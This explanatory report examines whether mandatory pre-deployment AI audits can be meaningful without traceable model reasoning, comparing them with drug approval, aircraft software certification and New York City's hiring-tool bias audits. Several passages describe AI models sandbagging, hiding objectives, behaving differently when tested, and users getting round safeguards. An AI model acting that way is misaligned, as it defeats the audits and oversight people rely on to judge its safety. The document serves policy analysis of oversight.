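# Can mandatory pre-deployment audits of AI systems be meaningful when no one can trace how a model reaches its output?

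## What an audit checks and why a model's output cannot be traced

In an AI audit, someone who did not build an AI system examines it, or the company behind it, against stated claims or standards. A pre-deployment audit takes place before the company releases the system to customers or the public. Outside examiners routinely check company accounts, consumer products and food supply chains. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems still get less rigorous scrutiny.

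Audits of the most capable models have so far been mostly voluntary, but that may soon change. In the United States, an executive order of June 2, 2026 invites developers to give the government early access to new models and states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the American AI Security Act, a bill of November 10, would instead require developers to submit covered models to the National Security Agency before release. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits, and California has begun to regulate who may call themselves an AI auditor. Voters seem to care about AI. In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

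All these plans assume that an auditor can learn something useful. Yet no one can fully explain why a large model produces a given output. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) points out that even developers have limited insight into the internal mechanisms of their own models, and compares testing from the outside to doing biology without a microscope. Whether a mandatory audit can still be meaningful depends a good deal on what the auditor must show.

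### What "no traceable path" means

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, which computes its output through a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple cut-offs. These operations combine the numbers that stand for the input with other numbers, the weights, which are fixed during training. Anyone who holds the weights can log every intermediate number and replay the whole run later, so the common claim that nobody can trace how a model reaches its output is false if taken literally. A language model normally picks each next token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a list of probabilities, so the log has to include the random draws. Chips that split up the work differently may also round differently. Engineers can control for both.

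What nobody can supply is an account of those steps in human terms. A credit score shows the difference. Suppose a lender uses this formula, with income in tens of thousands of dollars, and lends to anyone who scores 75 or more:

score = 50 + 4 × income − 6 × missed payments + 3 × years in job

An applicant who earns $50,000, has missed two payments and has held the same job for four years scores 50 + 20 − 12 + 12 = 70, and the lender rejects the application. Each input's contribution is visible in the sum. Without the missed payments, the score would have been 12 points higher, at 82. Another $10,000 of income adds four points for any applicant.

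Now put one hidden layer between the inputs and the score. It holds two intermediate values, or neurons, and each has a cut-off at zero:

A = max(0, income − 2 × missed payments)

B = max(0, years in job − missed payments)

score = 50 + 6 × A + 3 × B

For the same applicant, A is 1, B is 2 and the score is 62, but the number of points lost to the missed payments depends on the order in which the income and the missed payments are added. Someone with four years in the job, no income and no missed payments also scores 62. Adding the applicant's income raises the score to 92, and adding the missed payments then lowers it by 30. In the opposite order, the missed payments lower the score by 6 and the income raises it by 6. The arithmetic is exact in both cases. The Shapley value from game theory averages the two orders to give 18, but this is a convention for sharing out credit and blame, and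 a different convention would give a different number.

A loan officer could still explain that this small network counts income only above $20,000 for each missed payment, and years in the job only beyond one year for each missed payment. The officer could also object to that rule. Interaction between inputs rules out a simple list of what each one contributes, but a person can still read the rule.

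At the scale of a language model, the individual steps can no longer be explained in words. A model with 100 billion weights performs very roughly 200 billion operations for each token, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 100 trillion. No engineer chose what the intermediate values should stand for. Training repeatedly adjusted the weights to reduce errors, and the intermediate values came to represent whatever quantities helped. A full log of a run would be accurate but useless to a loan officer trying to understand the output.

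One might hope to go through the neurons one at a time and label each. The main obstacle has the name superposition: a network can represent more features than it has neurons, so that one neuron serves several. A feature here is some property of the input that the network keeps track of. Take two neurons (whose values may fall below zero) and three features: that a text is in French, that it concerns medicine, that it contains a threat. Give each feature its own pair of neuron values:

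- French: (1, 0)
- medicine: (−0.5, 0.87)
- threat: (−0.5, −0.87)

Drawn on paper, these pairs are three arrows at equal angles. To detect a feature, a later layer multiplies the current values by that feature's pair, adds the two products and replaces a negative total with zero. A French text then gives 1 for French and 0 for the other two features. This lets two neurons represent three features, and it works well as long as the features rarely occur together. A text that is both French and medical gives only 0.5 for each of those features. Someone who sees only that the first neuron's value is −0.5 cannot tell whether the text is medical or contains a threat.

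Unlike the toy case, where the arrows are known, a real layer may have many times more features than neurons, and no one has a list of them. Tools for separating these features have had partial success on commercial models, but thorough analysis at that scale was still an open challenge when *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the field. Asking the model to explain itself does not solve the problem either. The paper cites evidence that the reasons language models give for their decisions tend not to match the reasoning that produced them.

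So "no traceable path" means that there is a complete record of the computation but no reliable explanation of it that a person could check against a rule.

### The parts of an audit

Definitions of an audit differ in emphasis. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) follows a recent MIT Press book in defining an audit as a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or characterises a system or the company that runs it, and count both as auditing. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues consider compliance audits, which check conduct against well-defined rules, the ideal where they are possible. But in much of AI safety the rules are still forming,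 so the auditor often has to help work out what counts as good, which is a practical reason to keep verification and evaluation together.

This report divides an audit into a claim, a standard, evidence, an auditor and a consequence. Suppose a developer claims that its new model will not help a novice make a nerve agent. The standard defines what counts as help and how much is too much. The evidence might be two weeks of transcripts in which chemists tried to get useful answers out of the model. The auditor is whoever judges those transcripts, and it matters who pays that person and whether they own shares in the developer. The consequence is what happens if the chemists succeed, which could be a delayed release or nothing.

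Nothing in this list obliges anyone to understand the inside of the model. Mechanism comes in, if at all, as one kind of evidence.

### What access lets an auditor do

The evidence an auditor can gather depends on the access the developer grants. Casper and colleagues sort access into the kinds below. They also describe grey-box access, which covers partial arrangements in between, such as showing the auditor the model's probability for each possible next token.

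| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can send inputs and see outputs | Run test sets, try by hand to provoke failures, try out attacks that worked on other models |
| White-box | The weights, internal activity and gradients, and the ability to train the model further | Search automatically for inputs that cause failures, revive suppressed abilities, study internal mechanisms |
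| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, internal test results, deployment details | Trace a fault to the data or to a decision, judge the developer's own tests, aim new tests at the gaps |

Black-box testing can show that a model fails on some input, but without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about the inputs that were not tested. Casper and colleagues also raise two practical problems. Black-box auditors cannot examine a model separately from the filters around it, so they may be testing the filters rather than the model. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

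White-box access makes the search much more efficient. A gradient measures how the output would shift if each part of the input, or each weight, changed slightly. An auditor can use gradients to move step by step towards an input that breaks the model, while a black-box tester has to guess. The resulting text often looks like gibberish, and a human tester would be very unlikely to type it. An auditor who can train the model further can also check whether a dangerous ability is gone or merely suppressed, since training on a few new examples is sometimes enough to bring it back.

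Most of this is still behavioural evidence. The auditor looks inside the model to choose better questions, but reports how the model responded. Mechanistic evidence is a finding about how the internal computation produces the output, and a report labelled a "white-box audit" may contain none. Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with sycophancy, the tendency of a model to pander to the user's opinions. A black-box tester can tell the model that the user is a conservative, then that the user is a liberal, and compare its answers to the questions tested. An auditor with white-box access can train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity and see whether it can distinguish the two kinds of user. If the information is absent, the model cannot act on it, even on inputs nobody tested. But the classifier may also fail because it is too weak to find information the model does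 represent, so the evidence is only as good as the classifier.

Outside-the-box access, such as to documents and training data, is separate from how much access an auditor has to the model itself. An auditor with every document but no access to the model cannot run tests, though they may learn from the training data why a test came out as it did.

Companies have argued for less access. Google, lobbying on the draft EU AI Act in 2021, claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input and output audits. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It has some force against access to source code, because a neural network's behaviour comes from its weights and the code reveals little about them, but it has none against access to the weights. The more serious objection is that weights might leak. To reduce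 this risk, Casper and colleagues propose that auditors work through interfaces that let them run their analyses without being able to copy the model, or in secure rooms on the developer's premises. Diakopoulos argues that the right level of access depends on the question an audit is meant to answer, and has to be weighed against security, privacy and intellectual property.

### What the auditor has to show

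Audit reports mix claims that need very different evidence. Four kinds come up again and again in the cases that follow.

*A capability is present.* This claim is easy to establish, because a single clear success settles it. If a model writes working code to break into a test server, auditors know it can do so, even if they don't know how. It is harder for a developer to show that a capability is absent. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, usually declined requests for harmful content, but users got round its refusals and made it produce such content. A test that finds nothing may mean that the ability is absent, that the testers did not try hard enough, or that the model underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this in their scheme of four assurance levels.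 Their sample conclusion for the lowest level is that the auditors found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks within a three-week evaluation through an ordinary programming interface, which limits the claim to what that search could find.

An audit can also use ordinary statistics to check that an error rate is below a bound. If a model's true error rate were one in 1,000 or worse, it would have less than a 5% chance of handling 3,000 test cases without an error. An auditor who sees no errors in 3,000 cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, again without knowing how the model reaches its output. But the test cases have to be a random sample of the cases the model will meet in use, and the released system has to be the one the auditor tested. The bound doesn't cover attackers who deliberately search for rare inputs that make the model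 fail.

*A hidden objective is absent.* A hidden objective is a goal that shapes what a model does but that the model does not reveal when asked or tested. This claim is the hardest to support with behavioural evidence, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would produce the same transcripts as one that always behaves well, and more tests of the same sort would not distinguish them. Evidence from inside the model might, but the methods for obtaining it are the least ready. The third of the four assurance levels requires white-box access to all of a company's models and comprehensive interpretability research, which explains their internal computations in terms people understand. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that level not yet feasible, but thought it possible by early 2027 if serious investment began soon.

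An audit can check whether a procedure was followed, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised and whether the right person signed off on the release. An auditor could answer these questions with complete confidence from logs, documents and interviews while knowing nothing about the model. A sample conclusion for the second assurance level is partly of this kind: the auditors reproduced the company's internal capability tests and confirmed that it had respected its own release gate. This does not establish whether the gate was in the right place.

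### When an audit is meaningful

Critics of mandatory audits have two fears, and they point in opposite directions.

One way an audit can fail is by becoming a checkbox exercise, which a company can pass by completing a procedure, whatever the actual risk. Brundage and colleagues trace this partly to Goodhart's law, the observation that people who have to hit a measured target start to optimise for the measure and lose sight of what it stood for. Rigid standards also become outdated, because models change within months and standards take years to develop. A narrow scope can also let a company formally meet its commitments while leaving the worst risks unexamined. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

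Business groups have for some time voiced the opposite fear, that the law will demand what current methods cannot deliver. In comments on AI accountability collected by the NTIA, a US government agency, members of the trade association TechNet called it premature to mandate any independent third-party audits. That objection seems too broad, because auditors can already check some of the claims described above. It is much stronger against rules that require explanations. Guidelines that India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, issued on November 4, 2026 include explainability among the areas an auditor must cover for all but low-risk systems. In response, *CERT-In's AI Audit Rules Need Teeth*, a commentary in The Quint, argues that large language models cannot fully explain themselves. It proposes accepting behavioural tests and decision logs for routine uses, with a far higher bar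 where a loan, a job or a welfare benefit is at stake. This compromise is awkward because it sets the higher bar where an explanation matters most, even though the models are no easier to explain in those cases.

The two problems can also make each other worse. If a rule requires something that no one can do, companies and auditors will still have to file paperwork, but it won't show that the requirement was met. Brundage and colleagues make a related point about the supply of auditors, writing that "asking the impossible" encourages corner-cutting.

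As a working test, an audit is meaningful if a system can fail it, its evidence bears on the claim being audited, and a failure changes what happens next.

An audit can come out badly only if the auditor has a real chance of finding the fault, which usually means choosing the tests and being free to widen the search when something looks odd. If the company limited the scope to its strengths, the audit does not meet this condition, even if every finding is true. Opacity matters most for the condition about evidence. Three thousand clean answers are evidence about a model's error rate but hardly any evidence about whether it has a hidden objective, and a signed release form is evidence only about procedure. An auditor who cannot trace the model's reasoning can still meet this condition by limiting the audit's claims to what the evidence supports.

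The last condition has little to do with science. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that Bogen, who founded the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, says outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools. Current proposals differ widely on what those tools should be. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, written by an advocate of outside verification, contrasts two of them. Anthropic's framework would let government block or deter the deployment of a model that assessors find unacceptably risky, while OpenAI's blueprint would give government an advisory role. The American AI Security Act would generally require a developer to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. But the agency would have only 30 days for its review, with one possible 30-day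 extension, and the developer could release the model if the government missed the deadline.

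## Medicines and aircraft software: approval with and without a known mechanism

A common reply to worries about opaque AI models is that governments already approve products nobody can explain, above all medicines. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, argues that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public and should do the same with its most powerful AI models. Medicines are a better example than cars, because American car makers certify for themselves that a vehicle meets federal crash-safety standards and can then sell it without government approval. Aircraft software is a useful contrast to medicines, because its regulators expect engineers to account for every line of code.

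### What US law asks of a new medicine

In 1962 Congress first required drugs to be effective as well as safe. Since then, companies have had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) "substantial evidence" that a new drug works before they can sell it in the United States. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for drug companies, gives the legal definition of this evidence as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug will have its claimed effect under the conditions of use on its label. To approve the drug, the FDA must also judge that its benefits outweigh its risks for that use.

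In the 2019 draft, FDA wrote that it had generally interpreted the law as requiring at least two such trials, each convincing on its own. Since 1997 the law has also allowed one trial plus confirmatory evidence. The 2026 draft makes that former exception the central approach, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's commentary *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026).

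The definition does not require anyone to know how a drug works, and for some drugs nobody does. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, yet a lithium label reproduced in DrugCentral, an online drug database, includes the sentence "The mechanism of action of lithium as mood stabilizing agent is unknown." A labelling rule for older drugs in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, requires companies to include a statement on the label if a drug's mode of action is unknown.

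Doctors don't know why lithium steadies mood, but they know where the drug goes in the body, how fast it leaves and roughly when it becomes poisonous. A lithium label on the FDA website opens with a warning about toxicity and later describes how the gut absorbs the drug. Because of the risk of toxicity, doctors measure the level of lithium in their patients' blood. Someone who tests an AI model only through its inputs and outputs has no comparable knowledge of what happens in between.

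### Why a trial supports a prediction

Suppose a company tests a pill for depression on 1,000 patients. It randomly assigns 500 to the pill and 500 to a placebo. After two months, 300 patients on the pill have improved, compared with 200 on the placebo.

Many people with depression get better anyway, and the 200 show how many. Because chance alone decided who got the pill, the two groups should differ only by chance in age, severity, diet and everything else, including factors nobody has thought of. If the pill did nothing, a gap of 100 patients would come up less than once in a million such trials, so the pill almost certainly caused most of it. This reasoning needs no theory of how the pill works, but it does need blinding, which means that neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who got what. FDA warns that a trial may not count as adequate if patients can often tell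 from the drug's effects that they are taking it and that knowledge could influence the measured outcome, such as how far they walk in six minutes.

The trial showed what the pill did to 1,000 people. Predicting what it will do for the next patient requires some further conditions. The pill in the pharmacy has to be the same product, at the same dose, as the pill in the trial. The next patient has to resemble the trial patients and take it for the same illness, which is why FDA wants trial entry criteria to reflect the people who will use the drug. Human biology also has to stay much the same from year to year, which it does.

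Even then, the trial may miss rare or slow harms. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of appearing among 500 people taking the drug. The FDA notes that a trial large enough to show that a drug works may be too small or too short to show that it is safe, and the agency can require more studies after approval. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, when a longer trial showed a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes.

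### The price of not knowing the mechanism

The FDA does not require a known mechanism, but for statistical reasons a company without one may need stronger trials. By the usual convention, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. Suppose a working drug has a 90% chance, and half of the drugs that reach this stage work. Out of 1,000 drugs, 450 working ones and about 12 useless ones would pass, so fewer than 3% of the drugs that pass would be useless.

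Now suppose nobody understands the disease or the drugs, and only one drug in ten works. This time 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones pass, so a fifth of the passes are mistakes. The trials are as good as before, but a pass is weaker evidence that a drug works. A second independent trial of each drug would bring the share of mistakes below 1%. The FDA likewise concludes that one trial at the usual threshold may not be enough when scientists poorly understand the disease and the drug's mechanism.

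Knowing how a drug works can also reduce the trial evidence it needs. If a single faulty gene causes a disease and the drug corrects the fault, FDA may accept evidence about the mechanism as support for a single trial. FDA's February draft, *Considerations for the Use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), applies the same reasoning to genome editing and RNA-based therapies that only a limited number of patients can ever test. AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026) explains that the company must identify a specific abnormality clearly connected to the disease and develop a therapy that directly targets the cause.

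In medicine, large trials and a known mechanism can partly substitute for each other. Lithium's mechanism is unknown, but there is evidence from a great many patients. A gene therapy for a mutation that only five children carry can't be tested in a large trial, so the case for approving it rests more on its known mechanism. A drug with neither a large trial nor a known mechanism would be very hard to approve.

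### How engineers trace aircraft software

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe accept a standard called DO-178C as a way to show that aircraft software is fit to fly. It grades software by the worst result a failure could have. Level A covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, such as flight controls, and Level E covers software with no effect on safety.

The standard's central requirement is traceability. For example, a system requirement might be that thrust reversers, which redirect an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing, must never deploy in flight. Engineers refine this into a detailed requirement, such as that the reversers may deploy only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has turned on either of two switches. They then write code and tests for it. They must be able to trace any requirement to its code and tests. They must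 also be able to trace any piece of code back to the requirement it serves, which exposes functions that nobody asked for.

Engineers then run the tests and measure how much of the code's structure the tests exercised. At Level A they have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. The reverser rule has three conditions and so eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

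| Wheels on ground | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Reversers may deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | on | off | yes |
| no | on | off | no |
| yes | off | off | no |
| yes | off | on | yes |

The first two rows differ only in the wheels, the first and third only in switch 1, and the last two only in switch 2. If some code never runs during the tests, the engineers have to find out why. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong in the program.

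The best-known safety limit in aviation, which applies to the aircraft's systems as a whole, is that any catastrophic failure condition on a large aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this limit from accident records, which showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of those accidents were due to failures of aircraft systems, a rate of one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, and divided that rate by a hundred.

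No one can confirm such a rate through test flights, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. For hardware, engineers combine the failure rates of parts and add backups. They have no comparable way to calculate a rate for software, and DO-178C does not assign one. The standard relies on disciplined development, so the evidence is mostly about procedure. Even if every line of code can be traced to a requirement, the requirement itself may be unsafe. The Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, as its design allowed, and two crashes killed 346 people.

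### Why a trained network breaks the chain

Suppose an aircraft uses a neural network to find the runway in camera images. Engineers can trace the requirement "find the runway" to the network as a whole, but no further. They can't identify the weights that handle runways in rain, for example. They also can't trace each weight back to a requirement. Some weights may respond to a painted sign that happened to stand near many runways in the training images, but engineers can't identify those weights as code that serves no requirement.

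Coverage also stops being informative, because the program that runs the network is short and goes through nearly the same steps for every image. A handful of images can run all of its code. If someone altered the weights so that the network missed every runway at night, measured coverage would still be 100%.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing a substitute called learning assurance. Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* traces the idea to a joint study with a Swiss start-up. The fullest version is in EASA's 283-page concept paper, *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. EASA describes the method as a W-shaped learning process. Engineers usually draw software development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests. Training adds a second V, which makes the W.

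For the runway network, the engineers would first define the operating conditions: the kinds of runway, the weather and light, the distance, and the camera. They would collect images, check that these cover the conditions, and set some aside. After training the network on the rest, they would test it on the images they had set aside. They would then convert it to run on the aircraft's hardware and test it again, because the conversion can change its behaviour. The trace now leads from the requirements to the data, the training process and the test results. EASA also has objectives for explainability, but engineers do not have to give a reason for each weight.

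EASA's newest text, NPA 2025-07, is a formal proposal written in response to the EU AI Act, and EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. The methods are still incomplete, and EASA acknowledged in connection with the concept paper that several areas need more research before companies have practicable ways to comply. This is a mild form of the worry that rules will arrive before the methods needed to meet them, and it concerns narrow systems with a human in charge.

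### Which conditions hold for a general-purpose model

Randomised comparison carries over well to AI. A developer can randomly give half a group of novices the model and the other half only a search engine, then compare how far each half gets with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. It can also put the same question to identical copies of a model thousands of times, while a drug company has no identical copies of a patient to test. Choosing which outcome to measure is harder. FDA prefers to measure how patients feel, function or survive, and accepts a surrogate, such as a laboratory value, only with scientific evidence linking it to one of those outcomes. The share of harmful requests that a model refuses in a test is a surrogate for harm in the world, and there is usually little evidence linking the two.

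A developer can in principle keep an AI product fixed by freezing the model's weights, but in practice developers keep changing the model, the filters around it and the tools it can use. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. Drug companies also change their products, but they can often rely on the original trial if they show that the new version produces similar drug levels in the body over time. AI developers have no accepted measurement for showing that an earlier audit still applies to a new version of a model.

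The condition about use and population is the one that general-purpose models most clearly fail. They have no equivalent of a drug's label, which names an illness and a group of patients, and people will use them in ways their developers did not imagine. Doctors also prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, but the drug's approval is no evidence for those uses, and a trained professional makes the choice. When a company wants to extend an approval from adults to children without a full new trial, the FDA looks for evidence that the disease, the drug's action in the body and the response to treatment are similar in both groups. So even in medicine, extending an approval beyond the kinds of patients in the trial takes some knowledge of what happens inside the body.

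Audits of AI models also face two problems that drug trials do not. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas a pill works the same way whether or not anyone is watching. Attackers also search for inputs that defeat a model's safeguards and can share them with everyone, while no one searches the population for the one patient a drug will harm.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor its use after release and withdraw it in a day, though it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. In June 2026, as Sexton recounts, the US government effectively suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 worldwide after another company found a way round its safeguards. He criticises the order as improvised, since no systematic evaluation had found Fable 5 riskier than other models. Monitoring works best for harms that build up slowly enough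 to notice, and it would come too late if the first serious failure helped someone release a pathogen.

### Whether behavioural approval is enough

People who think behavioural approval is enough can point out that lithium has helped patients for decades, and that examiners license pilots and surgeons without looking inside their brains. They can also design approval to compensate for some of the missing conditions. Sexton proposes evaluations that continue during development and after release, early access for trusted defenders of critical infrastructure, and decisions that expire and are as reversible as possible. He accepts that calling a model safe is an assessment and that unknowns remain.

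An examiner can infer less from testing a language model than from testing a pilot. An examiner who watches a pilot land in a crosswind can infer a good deal about the pilot's other landings, because long experience with people has shown which skills go together. Experience with language models is much shorter, and they can fail at easy tasks after succeeding at hard ones.

One can oppose behavioural approval of general-purpose AI models and still accept that regulators don't always need to know the mechanism. FDA can accept lithium without a known mechanism because the conditions for learning from trials hold. It can consider a gene therapy with only a handful of patients because scientists know what the therapy corrects. For a general-purpose model, several of the trial conditions fail and the mechanism is also unknown. EASA compensates for a missing mechanism by defining the operating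 conditions tightly, but a general-purpose model doesn't have narrow operating conditions.

This argument seems right about whether a model is safe to release, the question Sexton wants evaluators to answer before launch. The FDA does not answer a question that broad about any drug. But the argument does not rule out narrower approvals. For example, a regulator could approve a frozen model that only sorts insurance letters, based on tests on a random sample of letters, and require new tests after every change. It could also accept a trial as evidence that novices using a particular version of a chatbot got no further with a particular task than novices without it.

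## New York City's hiring law: a required audit of outputs alone

Unlike a general-purpose model, hiring software has a narrow use. It sorts job applicants, and an auditor can count whom it lets through. In 2021 the New York City Council passed Local Law 144, which forbids employers to use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city began to enforce the law on July 5, 2023. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) call it the first law in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law has been in force long enough to have a track record, unlike the newer audit duties on frontier developers.

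### Who needs an audit

The law applies to jobs based at an office in the city, including remote jobs attached to one. It covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, ranking or similar output, but only if that output "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined this phrase in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An employer needs an audit if it relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors. For example, an employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and a phone interview 60% does not need an audit, but it would if the weights were reversed.

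The auditor must not have worked on the tool, be employed by the employer or the vendor, or have a financial stake in either. DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors. The employer must make sure the audit is done, although a vendor can arrange one audit for several customers to share.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit in the careers section of its website, with the date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but add that the law does not specify whether violations are counted by tool, applicant or job posting.

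### What the impact ratio shows

Suppose a tool screens 100 men and 80 women and selects 40 men and 24 women for interviews. The selection rates are 40% and 30%. To get the impact ratio, the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, so the ratio for women is 30% / 40% = 0.75. The auditor does the same for race and ethnicity, and then for combinations such as Asian women or Black men. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies have long used, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

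The calculation requires only a list of applicants with their groups and results. It would be the same whether a neural network, a points formula or a recruiter had made the decisions. It shows that, among these 180 people, women passed at three-quarters the rate of men.

The result is weaker evidence about the next 180 applicants. If men and women each had a 36% chance of selection, about one in six audits of this size would still show a gap of at least ten percentage points in either direction. With ten times as many applicants, a gap that large would almost never arise by chance. The rule does not require auditors to report this calculation, and DCWP's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), sets no specific standard for statistical significance.

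The ratio also leaves the cause open. The tool might mark down gaps in employment, one of several stand-ins for protected characteristics that Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) describes. Or the men and women might have applied for different jobs:

| | Men who applied | Men selected | Women who applied | Women selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 50 | 30 | 20 | 12 |
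| Job B | 50 | 10 | 60 | 12 |
| Both | 100 | 40 | 80 | 24 |

Here the tool selects 60% of each sex for job A and 20% of each for job B. The ratio is 1.00 in both jobs, but the pooled ratio is 0.75 because a larger share of the women than of the men applied for job B, which is harder to get. Pooling can also hide a gap that exists in every job. DCWP allows an audit to combine data from several employers even if they used the tool to fill different kinds of positions.

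The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool picks people who do the job well. A tool that chose at random would get close to 1.00 for every large group. An employer could track how the people it hired perform, but nobody observes how the rejected applicants would have performed. Employers don't have to publish a ratio for their human recruiters, so an applicant can't tell whether a tool's 0.75 is worse than the recruiters' ratio.

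A single selection can also change a small group's ratio substantially. In an example in DCWP's rule, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have made it 0.90. An auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data if the summary gives the group's numbers and a reason. This is statistically sensible, but it means the audit can offer the smallest groups very little.

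For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it misses differences elsewhere in the range of scores. They work for Holistic AI, a firm that audits such tools. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio between the two groups' shares is 1.00. But if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20, no woman gets an interview.

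### An audit that no tool can fail

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. According to DCWP's guidance, the law requires no specific action based on the results. Another worked example in DCWP's rule shows a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", with ratios of 0.58 for white applicants and 0.65 for Asian applicants. An employer could post that table and still comply fully with the law.

This is a serious defect by the working test in the first section, because a tool cannot fail the audit. The employer's legal duty ends once it has hired an auditor and put the table online, which makes this a checkbox audit by design.

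Any consequence has to come from discrimination law. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that a state amendment of December 2025 strengthened this law by expressly recognising claims based on a practice's discriminatory effect, even without intent. An employer that uses a tool with such an effect has to show that it is job-related and necessary for the business. Federal policy has moved the other way since an executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give such claims low priority. A low published ratio could still help a plaintiff in a New York court, so employers have a good reason not to publish one.

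### What researchers found on employers' websites

Wright and colleagues tested compliance about five months after enforcement began. They had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

That 5% is not a compliance rate, because nobody outside these companies knows how many of them needed an audit. An employer with nothing on its website may use no such tool, or may give the tool's score too little weight to come under the law. It may have emailed its notices to applicants, or it may have seen a bad result and decided not to publish it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an observer who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law.

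Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% were above 0.8. These ratios may be typical of hiring tools, but they are weak evidence about undisclosed tools because employers with worse ratios had a strong incentive not to publish them.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. According to an industry report, over 98% of those companies have applicant tracking software, though the law doesn't cover all such software. Some employers replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier figures.

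Gerchick and colleagues' most damaging finding concerns applicants whose sex or race the employer does not know. The auditor must report how many there are but leave them out of the ratios, and DCWP does not let anyone infer the missing data. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.90, along with 30 of another 100 people who did not state their sex. If those 100 were half men and half women, and the tool selected 25 of the men and 5 of the women, the true ratio would be 0.63. If it selected 5 of the men and 25 of the women, the tool would favour women. The researchers show that many of the audited tools could breach the four-fifths rule once the missing applicants are counted. They did not show that the tools do breach it, and nobody could show that from the published tables.

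### What the state found at the enforcing agency

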